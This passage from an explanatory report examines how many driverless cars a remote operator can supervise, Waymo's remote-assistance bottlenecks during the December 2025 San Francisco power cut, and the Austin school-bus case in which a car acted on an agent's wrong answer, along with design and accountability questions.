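If better software doubled the neglect time to 20 minutes, the estimate would rise to 41 vehicles. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds, perhaps with a better display, would have the same effect.

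The estimate leaves no slack, however. Each taxi takes 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 630 seconds, so 21 taxis take all of it. The operator has no time for a break or for a session that runs long.

### Waiting and switching

Two taxis may also need help at the same time, and then one has to wait. If requests arrive at random and session length varies around its 30-second average, a standard queueing model gives an average wait before the operator starts helping of about 95 seconds for 21 taxis and about 19 seconds for 10. Waiting 95 seconds does little harm at the kerb but might do a lot on a tram line, so whether 21 taxis is acceptable depends on where they are waiting.

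Switching between vehicles also takes time. Crandall and colleagues include the time an operator spends working out the vehicles' circumstances, choosing which to help, and watching their progress. If switching adds 15 seconds to each 30-second interaction, the estimate falls from 21 vehicles to 14. It falls to 11 with the 29 seconds from the 2004 field trials, and to 4 with the 162 seconds.

For these reasons, Crandall and colleagues consider neglect time and interaction time useful but too simple to predict how a team of vehicles will perform. Their model uses records of operators at work to estimate how a vehicle's state changes with and without the operator's help, how long the operator takes to switch between vehicles, and which vehicle the operator chooses next. A computer simulation then repeats the cycle of switching, choosing and helping. In a simulated search and rescue mission,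 they found the model described the team's performance accurately and could predict the effects of changing the display or the vehicles' autonomy.

Which vehicle the operator helps first matters because an operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may help four taxis at the kerb before the one on the tram line. Trust can affect this choice and the time taken to switch between vehicles. Crandall and colleagues list trust among the influences on operators, alongside workload and situation awareness, but their model represents only the combined result. An operator may switch slowly because the screen is confusing or because distrust leads them to check on other taxis, and a company would need other evidence to tell which.

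The model also assumes that trouble with one vehicle does not cause trouble with another, which isn't always true in city traffic.

### Monitoring three to nine cars

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise ranged from 2 to 12. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, they vary mainly because participants in most experiments had to help the vehicles as well as monitor them, and the time needed to help depends on the task. In the Coventry experiment described earlier, participants only monitored the cars and passed any in trouble to someone else.

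Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People with only three cars tended to micro-manage, so giving an operator fewer vehicles doesn't always lead to better decisions.

The results for nine cars are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people could manage a temporary surge to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University announced that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true if the drop was visible but not statistically significant, or if it affected only some measures. Until this is resolved, it would be sensible to treat nine as a short-lived peak rather than a normal workload.

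The fan-out formula would have suggested a much higher number. Each car needed help about once every 10 minutes, and participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. Using these as the neglect and interaction times gives a fan-out of 47. The formula overestimates here because it counts only the time spent on cars in trouble, whereas participants also had to watch all the others to spot problems. Even with nine cars, a real problem arose only about once every 67 seconds, but participants also had to attend to harmless stops in between.

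Problems would be much rarer in a mature robotaxi service, so the operator would have fewer decisions to make but more time to get bored. Fifteen-minute trials with novices can't show how many cars an experienced operator could watch through a whole shift.

### Working with an automated planner

Software can reduce the operator's workload by assigning tasks to vehicles, but only if the operator lets it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had people supervise a simulated network of different types of uncrewed vehicles. A planning program prompted them to consider new schedules at three rates.

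Frequent replanning could create a high workload and make the whole network perform worse. Operators who ignored the program's prompts and asked for new plans of their own in quick succession added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People who played video games tended to follow the program more and performed better.

Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft. This fits the idea that too little trust can reduce the number of vehicles a person can manage, because a distrustful operator redoes work the software has already done. But the link may have another cause, and a general dislike of drones isn't the same as distrust of a particular planner.

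In Clare's later experiment, described earlier, however, intervening usually improved on the program's schedule, and gamers seemed to trust the program too much. Following a planner makes sense when its schedule is better than the operator's would be, or when improving it would take attention that another vehicle needs more.

### Answering requests from a large fleet

Waymo's remote assistants can each cover far more cars than the people in Coventry because they don't watch the cars. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. By the fan-out formula, an agent who spent 30 seconds on each request could support 43 cars if each one drove for 21 minutes between requests.

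This ratio is only a rough guide to workload. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including any that were charging or under repair, so each agent had fewer than 43 active cars. But the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose work after a collision can take much longer than answering a question.

The agents also work as a pool, so no car has to wait for a particular person. Pooling works well when requests are unrelated, because a quiet minute in Phoenix can offset a busy one in Los Angeles. It helps much less when one event causes hundreds of requests at once.

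Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a minute and each takes 20 seconds. (These are assumed figures, not Waymo's.) That is 2,000 seconds of work every minute, enough to occupy about 33 agents. A company with 70 agents on duty would probably have plenty to spare, but if requests tripled to 300 a minute, there would be 6,000 seconds of work and the company would need 100 agents.

The 70 agents can answer only 210 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 90 every minute. After 10 minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than four minutes for an answer. The queue would eventually grow more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

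### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Videos showed Waymo taxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The backlog described earlier left some of them waiting for an agent to confirm that they could cross a junction where the traffic lights were out.

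Waymo (2026) gave the state's passenger-transport regulator a fuller account in January. The city's emergency and transport agencies gave theirs two weeks later, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cope | Waymo |
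| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
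| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the state's reporting rules count as stoppages. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

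SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area and some must have stopped more than once. Waymo also points out that the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion or other drivers, so not all of them were cars waiting for an agent at a dark signal.

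The delays still had serious consequences. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Immobilised cars blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA cautions that staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

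Waymo's hotline for emergency services became a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

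Outsiders can't calculate how understaffed Waymo was, because the company hasn't published how many requests it received that evening or how many agents were on duty. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. But a rough calculation shows how easily delays could arise. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once, and 70 agents had done nothing but answer requests, taking 20 seconds for each, the last car would have waited about four minutes. It might then have reached another traffic light without power a few streets later.

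Traffic would have made this worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. The third car in a line can't proceed until the first has moved, so agents who treat each request separately can waste answers on cars that are still blocked. Crandall and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of dependence between vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing partly supports this. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged, and the city's reports peaked after the suspension, when cars were still on the streets. Suspending service earlier would have left fewer cars to clear.

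The software's design also contributed, because the cars were programmed to wait for an answer. Waymo says it added these confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. The checks reflected how much its engineers, rather than the agents on duty, were willing to trust the software. A check that takes one agent a few seconds causes little delay in a small fleet, but in a large one, hundreds of cars may need the same check at once.

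Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the assumed example above, cutting requests from 300 a minute back to 100 would mean Waymo needed 67 fewer agents. SFCTA reports that Waymo has also begun to rank operational problems by priority and has given its hotline staff more training. Waymo told the hearing that it can add agents as demand rises, but KQED reports that it couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

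Some critics focused on where Waymo's agents work. About half are in the Philippines, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Tesla argued that its own American staff would be more reliable, Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Local knowledge might help agents answer some questions faster. But by Waymo's figures, a signal takes only about a tenth of a second longer to reach its centres abroad, so distance can't explain waits of several minutes.

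Neither of California's two regulators of driverless cars appears to have published a formal finding on the power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal in the same proceeding, covers topics such as exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on the power cut. The best evidence therefore comes from the company whose cars stopped and the city agencies that had to work around them.

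### Staffing ratios

Other robotaxi companies have reported ratios to their investors. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) gives figures for two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, taken from a newsletter that follows their earnings calls:

| Company | Vehicles per remote operator |
|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 43 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 |
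| WeRide in Saudi Arabia, early 2026 | 3 |
| Pony.ai, early 2026 | 20 |

WeRide's ratio of vehicles to operators quadrupled in a year, which suggests that its cars need less help than they did. But the ratio also depends heavily on the place, varying from 3 to 40 within one company. It doesn't measure how long cars wait for an answer, so a company could raise its ratio by letting them wait longer.

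California considered setting a legal limit. State Senator Dave Cortese told CBS News, in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, that remote operators should be "at the right ratio". His Senate Bill 1246 originally required one operator for every three passenger vehicles, but an amendment changed this to one for every five, according to a California Legislature analysis. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 operators on duty instead of 70.

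One operator for every five cars happens to match the number of cars at which awareness was highest in Coventry, but people there watched their cars continuously. At that ratio, most assistants who only answer requests would be idle on an ordinary day. They would be a large reserve for a power cut, but a limit on waiting times would address that problem more directly.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists the main provisions, including local technicians who can attend incidents and a duty to notify local governments of systemwide failures. The list doesn't include a staffing ratio, so legislators may have dropped it.

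Comparable figures for drone delivery are scarce, and the robotaxi ratios would be a poor substitute. A robotaxi can wait four minutes for an operator's answer, even if it blocks a street, but a drone in flight may not be able to. A sudden change in the wind can also affect every drone over a city at once, so many may need help at the same time.

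## When the operator is wrong and the vehicle obeys

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for an operator's answer. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, an operator gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, and the car broke the law by acting on it. A vehicle can depend on its operator too much as well as too little, and its designers determine how much it does when they decide what the software does with an answer.

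### A school bus in Austin

The fullest public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street is undivided, with two through-lanes in each direction. The morning was clear and dry.

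A Waymo car with nobody aboard, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and none hit anyone.

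Some news coverage claimed more than the investigators did. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events, and the software may have sent the question for another reason. School Bus Fleet (2026) attributed the illegal passing to human error in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*, but the NTSB has not made that finding.

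The NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The agency does not appear to have published any further findings by December.

### Why the agent might have answered "No"

The agent may not have seen the signals. The weather rules out fog and darkness, but not glare, blurred video or a passing car that hid the stop arms. Flashing lights can also appear unlit in a single video frame. Waymo has since run tests with the school district to study the light patterns on the district's buses, which suggests that the patterns can be hard to recognise, at least for software.

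The wording of the prompt could also have contributed, because it combines two questions. "No" would be correct if the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or if it was one with its signals off. The record doesn't show which of these the agent meant, or whether the agent pressed "No" by mistake.

The agent may have rushed, but the NTSB has not said how long the agent took to answer or how many other requests were waiting. The other cars may also have influenced the agent. Four had passed by the time the agent answered, and someone who saw traffic passing a bus might assume that it wasn't loading. But nobody has published what the agent could see, so we don't know whether the agent noticed any of those cars.

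Over-trust in the driving software is an awkward explanation for the agent's "No". The car was right to stop, so an agent who deferred to it would have answered "Yes". Answering "No" because the car seemed overcautious would be under-trust. Over-trust does fit in one form: the agent may have expected the software to catch a wrong answer, and so looked less carefully. The published evidence can't separate these explanations, because they all lead to the same answer.

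The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated video. The licence concern arose because Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan, which counts against that explanation. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an ordinary video delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't explain the mistake either, though a frozen picture might.

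A recording of the session would settle much of this. A month earlier, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in other school bus incidents it was investigating. In the same request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped bus, and how Waymo makes changes to the screen its agents use. The request covered incidents up to 3 December 2025, so it didn't include this one.

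### What the software can do with an answer

Whatever led the agent to say "No", the software had to use the answer somehow. The simplest design treats the answer as an order. This lets an operator overrule software that has mistaken a cloud of steam for a wall, but it means the vehicle also acts on any mistake the operator makes.

The software can instead treat the answer as evidence and combine it with what the sensors detect. Suppose the software first estimates a 90 per cent chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer this question correctly 98 per cent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. The initial odds are 9 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it reduces the odds to 9 to 49, or a chance of about 16 per cent.

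Suppose also that passing a loading bus is 100 times as harmful as waiting needlessly. The car should then move only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 per cent. At 16 per cent, it should wait and ask a second agent. If that agent also answers "No", the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent and the car can go. This assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if the same glare spoiled the picture for both.

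Weighing the operator's answer has a drawback when the operator is right. If the software puts the probability that the steam is a wall at 99.9 per cent, a correct answer from the same operator lowers it only to about 95 per cent, and the car stays stuck. The method works only if the software's confidence is well calibrated.

A veto is a compromise between these designs. The software accepts the advice unless a safety check rules it out. In an example Waymo gave Markey, a car delayed taking a route its agent had suggested because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. The agent's suggestion was reasonable, but the car had more recent information.

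This kind of check works better for paths than for facts, because the vehicle can use its sensors to compare a path with the objects in it. In Austin, the lane past the bus may well have been empty, in which case a collision check would have found no problem. The law requires drivers to stop anyway, partly because a child can step out unseen from behind a bus. If the software treated the agent's "No" as the final answer on whether that law applied, a check of the traffic rules would also have let the car through.

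The NTSB has not published how the software used the answer, so outsiders can't tell whether a check ran and found no problem or whether no check covered this kind of answer. They also don't know the software's confidence level before it requested help. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed, so the request alone doesn't show that confidence was very low.

A company could make the veto stricter for answers that would do more harm if wrong. A car might accept "Yes, the signals are active" from one agent, but need a second agent to agree, or a clear view of folded stop arms, before acting on "No". However, each extra confirmation would take up agents' time, which ran short during the San Francisco power cut.

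### What the companies promise

According to Markey's office, all seven companies that replied to the senator gave an assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. What they describe varies a good deal:

| Company | What happens to unsafe advice, according to the company |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can do so safely |
| May Mobility | The software must approve each suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
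| Motional | The software checks the surroundings as the manoeuvre begins, and does not proceed if it detects a risk |
| Nuro | The software overrides input that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | Operators' commands have to stay within a "safety envelope" |
| Waymo | The software refuses unsafe path suggestions, and can reject other advice |
| Zoox | The robotaxi does not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk |

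Waymo told Markey that its software is designed to refuse unsafe paths, and that it tests this with every release. It made a weaker commitment about advice in general, saying only that the software "can also reject" suggestions if it determines this is appropriate. A car could therefore still accept a remote operator's wrong answer about a bus.

Tesla's assurance is different because its operators can drive the car themselves. Tesla's letter gives examples of the safety envelope, including starting from a standstill, limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition. These would make a mistake slower and probably less harmful, but none of them checks for a post behind the car.

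Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance and shows that remote operators have significant power over the vehicles. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a vehicle will ignore all dangerous advice. The case doesn't show that Waymo's check on paths fails, since the agent didn't suggest a path. One case also can't show how often the software rejects bad answers, because the public normally sees no sign of a rejected answer.

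Waymo responded to the preliminary report that it appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain a "committed and collaborative party" to the investigation, according to School Bus Fleet, which quoted the Austin broadcaster KXAN. When the investigation opened in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that there had been no collisions and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo did not explain in either statement why the car acted on the agent's answer.

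In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman (2026) argues that robotaxis will go on needing remote help, and that the division between advice and control distracts from the real issue, which is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. By that standard, the Austin case was a failure no matter how the blame is divided. By the same standard, a company deserves credit whenever an agent stops its software from making a mistake, which the companies' critics tend to leave out.

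### Cases in which the operator was not the cause

Most of what Waymo has disclosed about school buses concerns its software. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that similar incidents had likely happened before.

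Waymo traced the behaviour to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and move off to make room. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and then declared a recall. The recall report does not mention remote assistance.

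The January incident happened after the fix. As in the earlier cases, the software stopped the vehicle correctly and then drove on, but this time it did so after an agent's answer rather than by itself. Footage from a camera on the bus would look much the same in either case.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, states that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November 2025. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo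 appears to have said how many of these incidents involved a remote agent.

Remote staff also respond to incidents they did not cause. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars. She reported minor injuries. After the collision, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

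On 1 March, a Waymo car trying to make a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, then climbed in and drove it into a parking garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance took another route. Someone at the scene had to move the car at once, and the article doesn't mention any wrong advice.

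A vehicle can also go wrong by obeying directions from a person on the street. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A correct instruction can be out of date within seconds, as can a remote agent's path.

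### What a count of incidents can show

The public knows about the school bus incident in Austin largely because the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but this incident involved no crash. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses record violations automatically, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see one. A city without cameras could have just as many incidents but far fewer reports of them.

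Markey asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice and that the truck stays in control, which doesn't answer the question. May Mobility treated the details as confidential and referred Markey to NHTSA's crash data. Tesla left the question out of its list of answers. Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles, but this leaves out near misses and doesn't separate out incidents involving remote staff.

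Even a complete list would be hard to interpret while the companies don't publish how often their agents intervene. Suppose ten wrong answers led to traffic violations in one year. That would be one in 100,000 if agents gave a million answers that year, but one in 1,000 if they gave 10,000.

A count of zero has the same problem. If something has not happened in n attempts, a common rule of thumb is that the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A company with no incidents in 3,000 remote sessions could still have a true rate as high as one in 1,000. With 300,000 sessions, the limit would be one in 100,000.

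The rate of wrong answers is also a poor measure of whether remote help makes a service safer overall. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses, and its software alone would wrongly pass 20 of them. Agents prevent 18 of these violations but cause 3 new ones by giving wrong answers, so the fleet commits 5 violations instead of 20. A list of operator errors would include the 3 violations that agents caused but not the 18 they prevented, which would make the agents look like a hazard.

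To count prevented violations, a company would have to work out what the car would have done without help, for instance by replaying the situation in a simulator. But Waymo told California's passenger-transport regulator that it can't always be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each long stop by hand.

The comparison with human drivers has similar gaps. Human drivers in Austin were committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year before the district's recent improvements, while Waymo had about two dozen. But human drivers also meet far more school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than theirs, while Waymo claims that its record is better. To decide between them, we need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its figure.

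Some of the information exists but is not public. In the Santa Monica investigation, NHTSA asked where any remote assistance came from and how long the signal took. The public copy of Waymo's response includes the questions but not the answers.

### Who answers for wrong advice

Aurora and Motional both describe their software as responsible for the driving, even when it follows a person's suggestion. In engineering terms, this means the software makes the final decision. But software can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so in practice the consequences fall on a company or a person.

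In the school bus cases, Waymo received the citations and conducted the recall. The NTSB can name a probable cause and recommend changes, but it can't punish anyone or force a company to follow its recommendations.

Individual operators answer mainly to their employers. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations and coaches the operator responsible, dismissing them if the problem continues or is severe enough. Tesla takes operators off active duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Aurora investigates the cause of an error and may change its tools or procedures. If the agent in Austin misread an ambiguous prompt, rewriting the prompt would help all agents rather than only the one being coached.

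English law, as described earlier, would probably treat an agent who answered "No" to a question about a bus as an assistant rather than a driver, even though the answer set the car moving.

Koopman proposes a way to hold a company accountable without first deciding whether the software, an agent or both caused a violation. A human driver who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. Regulators could likewise give driverless fleets penalty points and make them stop operating, or avoid certain conditions, after too many violations. Since 3,000 cars will collect points faster than one driver, a fair system would have to adjust for how much the fleet drives.

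If one company were responsible for both the remote operator and the software, a family whose child had been hurt might care little which was more at fault. The question would matter more if one firm made the software and another supplied the operators, because the developer could blame the operator's wrong answer and the supplier could blame the software for accepting it.

Settling such a dispute would depend on records of what the operator saw and did. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens its remote assistance tool, and Tesla logs every remote action. Once a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to its agents, but it does record their screens. A screen recording may be better evidence than the car's video, which could show a stop arm clearly even if the agent's picture was too blurred to show it.
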